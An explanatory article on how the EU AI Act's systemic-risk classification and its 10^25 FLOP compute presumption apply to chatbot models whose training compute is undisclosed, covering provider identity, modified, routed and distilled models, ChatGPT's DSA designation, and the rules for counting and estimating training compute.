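# Applying the EU's systemic-risk classification to a chatbot whose training compute is undisclosed

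## What the law classifies and what it presumes

The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, puts extra duties on the companies behind a class of especially capable AI models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). One basis for classification is the amount of computation used in training. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the class if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Many companies do not publish how many operations it took to train the models behind their chatbots.

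The systemic-risk classification applies to a model, not to the chatbot, which is a product built around one or more models. A model falls into the class when it meets the Act's conditions, whether or not anyone outside the company can tell. A company that has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model must therefore report it to the European Commission and meet the other duties of the class, even if it has not disclosed the figure publicly. But the Commission has to get the figure from the company, or find some other basis for its case, before it can hold the company to those duties.

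### The number

By the Act's definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different products. Training such a model means adjusting its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the training data. Each adjustment takes a great many additions and multiplications of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers usually hold numbers with a fractional part. One of these steps is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the sum of them is the model's training compute. (The similar-looking FLOPS, operations per second, measures how fast a chip runs.)

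Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) justify using compute because it combines both in a single figure and because providers, the companies that develop models and put them on the EU market, can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission takes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with one billion parameters and a large training set, and the systemic-risk threshold is a hundred times higher.

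As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Only the higher figure, 10^25 FLOP, bears on systemic risk. That figure is cumulative, so fine-tuning and some generation of synthetic data count towards it along with the main training run.

### Two routes into the class

Article 51 of the Act sets out two routes to systemic-risk classification, and a model needs to meet only one. The European Commission's *Article 51* page gives the wording, following the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026. Under the first route, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", as evaluated with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks. Under the second, the Commission decides that a model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, taking into account criteria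 in Annex XIII such as the number of users. It can do so on its own initiative or after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises it.

The classification depends on two definitions. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. A systemic risk is a risk specific to such capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the model's reach or actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The standard for high-impact capabilities rises whenever the leading models improve, and the Commission accepts that it is not fixed.

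A moving standard like this is hard to apply, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. A presumption lets an authority prove one fact in place of another that is harder to prove. Here the Commission needs to establish the compute, and the provider must then bring evidence that the model does not have high-impact capabilities.

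Compute is evidence of capability, not the legal test itself. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, describes compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", judged by the state of the art when the Act came into force. The threshold is "initial", and the Commission should adjust it over time and supplement it with benchmarks. A 2025 analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons quoted the view that large numbers of models had probably passed the threshold already, while the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown that a company could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. If so, the threshold covers some models that are no longer near the frontier and misses some that are.

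A model below 10^25 FLOP whose capabilities match those of the best models is automatically in the class under the wording of the first route, which sets no minimum amount of compute. But a provider would struggle to know when this had happened. The Commission is supposed to specify the measuring tools in delegated acts, which are secondary legislation it can adopt itself, and it had not yet done so by July 2025. Until it does, under the guidelines, only two amounts of compute trigger the duty to report a model. One is the 10^25 threshold, and the other applies to companies that heavily modify a model that already has high-impact capabilities. A strong model below the threshold is much more likely to enter the class through the second route, a Commission decision. The Commission describes that route in its published answers to common questions as a way to cover such models.

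Training compute is the quickest basis for classifying a chatbot's model as posing systemic risk. If the compute is unknown, the Commission can still classify the model based on its capabilities and how widely people use it.

### Status by law and status by decision

Under the first route, classification by law, a model becomes a systemic-risk model as soon as it meets the condition, without anyone having to decide that it has. Designation is a Commission decision that gives the status to a particular model. The Commission can designate a model in two cases: when the model qualifies under the Annex XIII criteria, and when it met the first condition but its provider failed to report it.

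The difference shows in the date on which the duties begin. Take three imaginary models. Model A passes 10^25 FLOP on 10 May, and its provider reports it as the Act requires. Model B passes the threshold on the same day, but its provider keeps quiet until the Commission finds out and designates the model on 1 December. Model C never reaches the threshold, and the Commission designates it on 1 December because it is equivalent to the leading models. On the Commission's reading in the guidelines, the timeline looks like this:

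| Model | 10 May | 1 December | Duties run from |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: above the threshold, reported | Passes 10^25 FLOP | No decision needed | 10 May |
| B: above the threshold, not reported | Passes 10^25 FLOP | Commission designates it | 10 May |
| C: below the threshold | Nothing happens | Commission designates it and informs the provider | 1 December |

Model B is the relevant case when compute is undisclosed. The December decision records a status that the model has had since May, so the provider is responsible for any duties it neglected in between. It could also be fined for failing to report. Staying silent may delay the Commission's action, but the duties still began in May. Model C's provider, by contrast, had no systemic-risk duties before December.

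The provider of Model A may argue, when it reports the model, that the presumption is wrong in its case. The duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, and they end only if the Commission accepts it and informs the provider.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to the European Commission, models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This extra time depends on the model's launch date, not the chatbot's, so a chatbot that opened to the public in 2023 gets no extra time for a model that first reached the EU market in 2026.

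### What a provider takes on

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some duties. It must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 adds four more for systemic-risk models, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces in full. The provider must

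- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

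According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), systemic risks include attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, AI that escapes human control, offensive hacking, large-scale manipulation of people and damage to fundamental rights.

The Commission expects providers to assess and mitigate risk continuously throughout a model's lifecycle, which it interprets as starting with the main pre-training run and including the provider's later updates. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence is normally exempt from some of the documentation requirements and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. It loses these exemptions once the model is in the systemic-risk class.

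Since August 2026, providers have also risked fines. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum at €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company whose model is just above 10^25 FLOP and well behind the leading models therefore has good reason to contest the classification.

### Who decides

Only the Commission, and no national authority, can enforce these rules against providers of general-purpose models. It does so through its AI Office, and the Act defines every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

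The July 2025 guidelines, the source for the timeline above, do not bind providers. They set out the interpretation of the Act that the Commission will use in enforcement, so a provider that departs from them should expect a dispute, though it could win. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in the guidelines. Several points that matter for undisclosed compute, including the backdating of duties for a model like B, rest partly on the Commission's interpretation. The Commission has undertaken to update the guidelines as technology and the market change, and its page for Article 51 still refers readers to them.

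The consolidated law still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, a regulation that mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), enlarges the AI Office's role in supervising chatbots whose maker also develops the underlying model, but leaves Articles 51, 52 and 55 unchanged. There is no sign that a later delegated act has changed the threshold.

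The threshold could change without another full round of legislation. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Omnibus preserved the Commission's power to do so. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, would normally have three months to object before a new figure took effect, so providers should have some warning.

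The AI Office has started to use its enforcement powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models about their Article 55 duties. So three weeks into enforcement, the Office already had a working view of at least some of the companies that belong in the class.

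## From the chatbot to the model behind it

Before the AI Office can ask for a compute figure, it has to know which model the chatbot runs on and which company is responsible for that model. The chatbot's name may not be enough to identify either, because the company behind the brand may have trained the model itself, licensed it, or adapted one that another developer gives away. That company can also switch models without telling users.

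### The model and the system around it

AI models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own", according to Recital 97 in the Act's preamble, which the European Commission quotes in its Q&A. A model becomes a system when someone adds components such as a user interface. A chatbot is therefore a system, because it combines a model with at least a chat window and often a search tool and content filters. The rules for general-purpose models still apply after a company builds the model into a system, so putting a model in a chatbot does not remove it from the systemic-risk class.

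The Act defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but never "AI model" alone. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance across the field, collecting 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models. Many of those 43 explained a model only by its relation to a system. For today's neural networks, they propose that the model consists of the trained parameters and the architecture (the way the network is put together), while the system is the model plus everything else, including the interface. This distinction suits an inquiry into compute because training compute is the computation used to set those parameters, so adding a search tool to the chatbot doesn't increase the model's training compute.

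Regulators have already acted against a service over concerns about the model behind it. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.5, the service's model at the time. The ban ended after OpenAI added disclosures for users. But Sun and colleagues point out that this remedy did not address the data the model may already have absorbed.

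### Who the provider is

The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. Placing on the market means first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give examples such as offering a model for download, offering it through an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send it queries), and building it into a chatbot that first becomes available in the EU through a website or mobile app. A company that never sells its model separately has therefore still placed it on the market once people in the EU can use the chatbot, wherever the company is based.

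The simplest case is a company whose chatbot runs on its own model, as ChatGPT does. The company is the provider of both, so it has the duties for models in addition to any duties for systems. Since the July 2026 amendment, it also has one supervisor for both. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* says that the AI Office alone oversees a system when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model inside it, with exceptions for fields such as law enforcement and the administration of justice.

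A company is also the provider of a model if it has a contractor develop the model and then puts it on the market itself. In that case, the contractor may hold the records of the training compute. The European Commission decides case by case under whose authority a model was trained, and contracts are part of the evidence.

When a chatbot runs on another company's model, the model's developer is normally the model's provider, and the chatbot company is the provider only of the system. If a bank launches an assistant under its own brand using a model it accesses through a developer's API, the bank has duties for the assistant, but the Commission would have to ask the developer about training compute. The assistant's brand does not reliably show who provides the model, because the developer supplied the model to the EU market first and customers do not become its providers merely by building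 on it.

### When the developer has excluded the EU

A developer might supply its model only outside the EU, to a company that then offers a chatbot built on it to people in the EU. Under the guidelines, the model reaches the EU market when the chatbot does. The developer is still the model's provider unless it has excluded "in a clear and unequivocal way" the model's distribution and use in the EU, including its integration into systems meant for the EU. In that case, the chatbot company becomes the model's provider.

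Suppose an American developer licenses a model to a Canadian company, which uses it to launch a chatbot in France. If the licence does not mention Europe, the developer is the model's provider, even if it never planned to do business there. If the licence plainly rules out EU use, the Canadian company is the model's provider and takes on the model duties as well as the system duties. For a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the model duties include notifying the Commission and assessing systemic risks.

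Without this rule, a licence clause could leave a model in use in the EU with no provider. But the rule can impose the legal duty on a company that lacks the knowledge needed to fulfil it. The Canadian company did not train the model and may never have learned how much compute went into it. The developer knows, but it no longer has a provider's duties. An investigator who reads only the chatbot's terms of service would not learn which company is the provider, because that depends on the licence between the two companies.

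### A chatbot on a modified open-weight model

Some developers publish a model's weights, which make up most of its parameters, so that anyone can download and adapt the model. A company that builds a chatbot from such a model usually trains it further on its own data. The original developer remains the provider of the original model, even if another company hosts the weights. The remaining question is whether the chatbot company has become the provider of a new, modified model.

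The European Commission considers that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The test is relative because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so a fixed limit would cover people who make modest changes to large models. When the Commission published the test, it thought few modifications would meet it and described it as mainly forward-looking.

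The company needs to know the original model's compute to apply the test. If it cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, a fixed limit replaces the one-third calculation. That limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^24) if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3 × 10^22) if it is any other general-purpose model. The table applies both methods to four hypothetical original models.

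| Original model | Its training compute (FLOP) | Limit if the figure is known | Limit if it is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk | 6 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Systemic-risk | 1.2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Ordinary | 6 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Ordinary | 3 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

In every row the fallback is stricter than the real limit, and for the ordinary model in the third row it is about sixty times stricter. So when the original developer keeps its compute figure secret, companies that build on its model can become providers after much smaller modifications than if they had known the figure. However, the fallback applies only when the compute is impossible to estimate. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can find its parameter count, and may then need little more than the amount of training data to make an estimate.

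The fallback has another weakness. Its two limits differ by a factor of a hundred, and the chatbot company has to know whether the original is a systemic-risk model to choose between them. That usually depends on the original's training compute, which the company doesn't know.

If a company's modification of a systemic-risk model passes the limit, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The company must then notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties. If the original model was an ordinary one, the company's documentation only has to cover the modification and the new training data.

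Modification can also push an ordinary model past 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, the training compute of a model that reuses existing weights includes the compute used to train those weights. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and the chatbot company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. But the company has added less than a quarter of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the one-third test, and the original developer did not train the modified model. On a literal reading of the two rules, nobody has to report this model. The Commission could still argue that the change was significant, since the one-third test is only indicative, but the guidelines do not address how the two rules combine.

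If the chatbot company fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's API, without holding the weights, either company might count as the one that modified the model. The Commission decides this case by case too, and regards control over the weights as a potentially important factor.

### A chatbot with several models

A chatbot may send easy questions to a small, cheap model and hard ones to a larger model, or one company may route queries among models from several developers. The guidelines contain no separate rule for routing, so the ordinary rules apply to each model separately. Each model has its own provider, training compute and classification. If one model in a chatbot is classified as having systemic risk, that does not change the classification of the others.

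The separate models' compute should not be added together either. If a chatbot switches between three independently trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, none of them reaches the threshold. The guidelines do require a developer to add the figures when it merges the weights of several models into one, and merging these three would give a total of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But a router chooses which model answers without merging their weights, and it would be part of the system under the definition Sun and colleagues propose.

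A company could spread capability over several models that each stay below the compute threshold, and the chatbot as a whole might then perform better than any one of them. The presumption of systemic risk does not cover this arrangement, because the Act bases it on a model's training compute and sets no compute threshold for a system.

A company can change the model behind a chatbot without announcing it, so tests in May and November could involve different models even if the product name and menu stay the same. Before investigators can make much use of a compute figure, they need a list from the company of which models served EU users and when. The AI Office can demand this list through a request for information. Even with the list, it may be unclear whether two entries count as different models under the law.

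### One model across many releases

The European Commission uses the word "model" broadly. It considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Any later work by the same provider, or by others on its behalf, counts as further development of the same model, whether it happens before or after launch. The one-third test applies only when a different company modifies the model.

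The European Commission treats all versions from one large pre-training run by one provider as the same model. Providers often make small changes to models that are already on the market. Sometimes they make larger changes and sell the result under a new name, and people call it a "new model". The Commission found it hard to draw a good line between relevant and irrelevant changes, so it settled on this rule "for now" for the sake of legal certainty.

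Version numbers in a chatbot's menu do not reliably show whether two releases are the same model. Releases with different names may share one model, while similarly named releases may be separate models because they come from separate pre-training runs. The Commission accepts that distinguishing these cases may require non-public technical details of the training.

The broad notion also affects the compute count. A provider might pre-train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, launch it, and release three improved versions over the following year, each built on the previous version with another 10^24 FLOP of training. The third would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is past the threshold even though no single round of training reached it. The European Commission therefore expects a provider whose first estimate is below the threshold to keep tracking its compute throughout the model's lifecycle.

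The same notion can also give a provider more time to comply. Older models have until August 2027, and so do their later versions. A model released in December 2026 may therefore qualify if it descends from the pre-training run of a model that was already on the EU market in July 2025.

### The distilled "mini"

Many chatbots offer a smaller, faster version of the company's main model, often with "mini" or a similar word in its name. Developers can make such a version by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce the outputs of a large one, known as the parent. The small model can be far more capable than one would expect from its own training compute.

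Two passages in the guidelines are relevant to a mini, and they are hard to reconcile. Under the lifecycle rule, later development by the same provider belongs to the same model. The Commission adopted this broad notion of a model because techniques such as distillation make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins. This suggests that the mini is legally the same model as its parent. But under the annex on counting compute, the compute used to train a parent for distillation need not be included, which suggests that the mini has its own, much smaller figure.

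Suppose the parent took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The mini took 3 × 10^24, plus 10^24 to generate private training data with the parent, which also counts. If the mini is a separate model, its total of 4 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold, and its provider need not notify the Commission of it. If it is the same model as the parent, it is already in the systemic-risk class, and the provider's duty to assess and mitigate risks extends to it. When a chatbot's free version runs entirely on the mini, whether that version uses a systemic-risk model depends on which reading is correct.

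The broad reading has somewhat more support in the text. The annex excludes the parent's compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so the Commission evidently considered cases where parent and mini are one model. The exclusion would also still have a purpose under this reading, because it applies when one company distils another company's model. But the lifecycle rule covers development "downstream" of a large pre-training run, and the Commission does not explain whether a small network counts as downstream if it starts with fresh parameters and learns only from the parent's outputs. If training the mini itself involved a large pre-training run, the provider could reasonably argue that a new lifecycle had begun.

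A developer may start the mini from some of the parent's weights instead of fresh ones. The compute behind reused weights counts, so the parent's 5 × 10^25 FLOP would seem to count toward the mini's total, whether or not the mini was distilled. Two minis that behave almost identically could therefore have official figures more than ten times apart. Nobody could tell them apart by using the chatbot, so an investigator would have to ask the provider whether the mini had its own pre-training run and where its initial weights came from.

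The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether a parent model that the company never releases counts as placed on the EU market. They count internal use as placing on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others. One could argue that a parent is essential to a chatbot that runs on its distilled mini, or that its role ended with the training, before the service began. If the second argument is right, a company could keep its largest model in-house, offer only the mini in the EU, and have no model on the EU market above the threshold.

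The lifecycle rule does not apply when a rival distils the model from outside, because the rival is a different company and is not acting for the original provider. The rival is the provider of a new model, and the parent model's compute does not count towards the new model's total.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The European Commission has formally designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA regulates online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and places the heaviest duties on the largest. *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the official announcement of 31 August 2026, classifies ChatGPT as a Very Large Online Search Engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

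Under the DSA, a search engine is a service that takes a user's query, can in principle search the whole web for an answer, and may present the results in any format. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the Commission's reasoning that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that fits the definition. Whether a company offers its chatbot on its own or within another service can change the classification. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is.

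The threshold for designation is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI declared that ChatGPT met it. Search engine providers must publish their user numbers at least every six months. The figure for ChatGPT's search feature was 159.1 million at the time of the designation, and OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026.

The Commission can look beyond the company's own user count. The text of the DSA in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* allows it to use data the provider has reported, information it has requested, or "any other information available to the Commission". Most user numbers in the European Commission's list of designated services come from the companies, but the Commission itself determined Pornhub's, which is listed as "above 45" million. The Commission can also end a designation, as it did for Stripchat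 in May 2025. The list now puts Stripchat's users below 45 million.

ChatGPT's designation under the DSA has no bearing on whether the models behind it are systemic-risk models. The DSA designation applies to a service and depends on how many people use it, while the AI Act's classification applies to a model and depends on its capabilities, usually judged by training compute. If OpenAI replaced every model in ChatGPT with one trained on 10^24 FLOP and kept its users, the DSA designation would stand. A model trained on 10^26 FLOP would be above the AI Act's threshold even if its chatbot had only a thousand users in the EU. The Commission did not have to identify ChatGPT's models or measure their compute to decide that the service had enough users.

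The DSA and the AI Act both use the term "systemic risk", but with different meanings. Under the DSA, it covers harms that stem from a large service and its algorithms, such as the spread of illegal content or negative effects on minors and elections. Under the AI Act, it covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A company may therefore have to assess "systemic risks" under one law but not the other.

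The DSA may still bring out some information about the models. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the required risk assessment offers a chance to examine how OpenAI designs and uses the model, from training data to the ranking of outputs, and note that outside researchers will be able to request data. It is unclear how far the assessment and data access extend, because the published user figure covers only search, and many ChatGPT conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its assessment, but the Commission has yet to take a position. Researchers can use their access only to study the risks that the DSA covers and OpenAI's measures against them, so training compute would be at most a side issue.

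The number of users is one of the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act for designating a model as having systemic risk. But OpenAI's published figure covers users of a search feature, not of any particular model, and OpenAI warns against relying on it for anything other than the DSA.

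## What the provider must count and report

The provider has to work out a model's training compute from its own records, and the total depends on which computations it includes. The Act gives little guidance on what to include, though Recital 111 in its preamble describes cumulative compute as covering activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

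Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Commission decided against an exhaustive list because training methods vary widely and change quickly, so the guidelines give examples of what to include and what to leave out. These examples are clear enough for most models, but people could still disagree about what to count when a model is close to 10^25 FLOP.

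### What goes into the total

The provider must count any computation that directly updates the model's parameters, in pre-training and in all later training. Fine-tuning used to add little to the total. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that one stage of fine-tuning for Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, it estimates that about 20 percent of compute was spent after pre-training.

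The provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model, unless that data is publicly accessible. It adds up the forward passes, which are the computations a model performs to produce output without changing its parameters. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100, including the rejected ones, because it needed them all to find the ten. The guidelines make no exception for data from another company's model, so a provider that buys private synthetic data may have to estimate the compute used to generate it without knowing the model's size.

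Generating data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to train on it, so generation took roughly 540 times as much compute. Chatbot developers now do something similar with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training favours the successful attempts. The guidelines do not name reinforcement learning, but under the general rule the compute for those attempts should count.

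The compute used to train merged or reused weights also counts. Erben and colleagues think this can overstate what a model can do, because merging models does not add their capabilities together. For a model merged from ten others that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, they would count only the largest component's compute, 10^25 FLOP, while the guidelines point to the sum, 10^26. They concede that their method could let a company hide compute by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones.

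These rules apply when a provider checks a model against the systemic-risk threshold. For ordinary general-purpose models, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, so one model can have two correct compute figures.

### What the provider can leave out

The guidelines list six kinds of compute that a provider need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be indistinguishable from other public data;
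- evaluations, red-teaming and other purely diagnostic work, because they do not improve the model;
- exploratory research and failed experiments, if they help only through what the staff learn from them;
- training the parent of a distilled model;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during fine-tuning;
- recomputing intermediate results to save memory.

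The Commission gives no specific reasons for the last three. Recomputation only repeats work that the provider has already counted. For auxiliary models, Erben and colleagues give a possible reason, which is that it is very hard to tell how much of the compute spent on them contributes to the main model's capability.

The exclusion for public data gives companies an odd incentive to publish their synthetic datasets. Doing so could remove the compute used to generate the data from the total, although the model would be just as capable. The guidelines do not specify when the data has to become public.

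The rule on failed experiments is also hard to apply. Compute spent on rejected samples counts, but compute spent on failed experiments in synthetic data generation does not if the company discards the results. A company that generates a batch of data, finds it useless and starts again with a better method can call the first batch a failed experiment. If it had instead pooled the two batches and filtered out the bad samples, it would have to count both.

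Erben and colleagues would not count any of the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They see generating it as closer to assembling a dataset than to training, because the data remains useful for training other models. They add that an auditor would struggle to tell which parts of a dataset came from a model, or from which one. They also do not want the rules to treat companies that generate data in-house differently from those that acquire it elsewhere. They acknowledge, however, that Recital 111 explicitly mentions synthetic data generation. The Joint Research Centre says its experts' work informed the guidelines, but the Commission followed the recital on this point.

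### Two formulas

A provider can choose its own method of estimation. The guidelines describe two common ones, and the first starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs).
- L is the length of time they ran, in seconds.
- H is the theoretical peak performance of one chip, in FLOP per second.
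- U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak that the chips achieved.

If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results. Utilisation is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for earlier steps to finish. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60 percent for language models. H depends on the number format, since a chip can typically perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The guidelines count operations at every precision equally.

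The other formula starts from the model and its data:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes. The factor of six combines about two operations per parameter per token for the forward pass and about four for the backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change. A token counts each time the model trains on it, so in one of the Commission's examples, a model trained 164 times on 61 billion tokens has a D of about 10 trillion. Generating text needs only forward passes, so it takes about 2 · P · D operations, where P is the number of parameters in the generating model and D is the number of tokens it generates.

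The 6 · P · D formula assumes a dense model, which uses every parameter to process every token. Many models instead use a mixture-of-experts design, which activates only some parameters for each token. Such a model might have 1 trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active per token, and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.0 × 10^25 FLOP, nine times the threshold, if P is the total number of parameters, but 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, if P is the number of active parameters. The guidelines define P as the total number because they offer the formula only for dense models. Erben and colleagues recommend using the active parameters for mixture-of-experts models.

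The formula also leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text. The omission usually makes little difference. For Llama 3.1 405B, the simple formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 6 percent apart. But only about 5 percent of that model's training used very long texts. A model trained mostly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would need the more detailed calculation.

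The hardware formula counts everything that ran on the chips, so the provider has to subtract evaluations and failed runs. It misses work done on other companies' chips, such as generating synthetic data that the provider bought through an API. The model-based formula lets the provider calculate the compute for each training phase separately, but the provider has to remember to include every phase. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, but the Commission requires only one estimate.

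### A model just above the threshold

Suppose a company trains a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Leaving fine-tuning aside, the training takes

6 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is 10 percent below the threshold. But some of the training text was synthetic. The company had used an earlier model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens, kept the best 2 trillion for the training set, and published none of them. Generating them took

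2 × (1.0 × 10^11) × (1.0 × 10^13) = 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The total would be below the threshold without the compute used to generate synthetic data.

The company can check this against its hardware records. It used 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 45 days (3,888,000 seconds) to generate the data and train the model, with an average utilisation of 35 percent. The guidelines put the peak performance of an H100 at 989 TFLOP (trillion operations) per second. This gives

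8,000 × 3,888,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.35 ≈ 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP.

The two results are within about 2 percent of each other, but the hardware estimate depends heavily on utilisation. At 32 percent utilisation instead of 35, it would be 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the model would appear to be below the threshold.

The classification also depends on how the company treats its synthetic data:

| Treatment of the 10 trillion synthetic tokens | Compute added (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
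|---|---|---|---|
| All private, all counted | 2.0 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Half of them classed as a failed experiment | 1.0 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^25 | No, exactly equal |
| Only the 2 trillion kept tokens counted | 0.4 × 10^24 | 9.4 × 10^24 | No |
| All of them published | 0 | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |

The first row follows the guidelines, but the third does not, because the provider must count rejected samples. The second and fourth could be legitimate, depending on what happened.

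Erben and colleagues also proposed that providers should not have to track minor operations in detail if together they make up less than 20 percent of the total. Generating the synthetic data accounts for 18 percent here, so the company might never have calculated that figure, even though it decides the model's classification.

### The 30 percent margin

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's "best judgement", it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. The margin is there because precise estimates are difficult to make, especially before training is complete.

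If the company reports 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. A company whose true figure is 1.1 × 10^25 could also report 8.5 × 10^24 and stay within the 30 percent margin, because 30 percent more than 8.5 × 10^24 is just over 1.1 × 10^25. A provider could therefore report an acceptable estimate below the threshold for any model whose true figure is up to about 1.3 × 10^25.

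The margin only describes how accurate an estimate has to be. The presumption depends on the compute actually used, so the threshold remains 10^25 FLOP and does not rise to 1.3 × 10^25. Suppose the company estimates 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith and later finds from its chip logs that the true figure was 1.1 × 10^25. The model has been above the threshold since its training passed 10^25 FLOP, and the company has to notify the Commission. Strictly speaking, its notification may already be late. The earlier estimate would presumably help it argue against a fine, but the guidelines include no guarantee of this.

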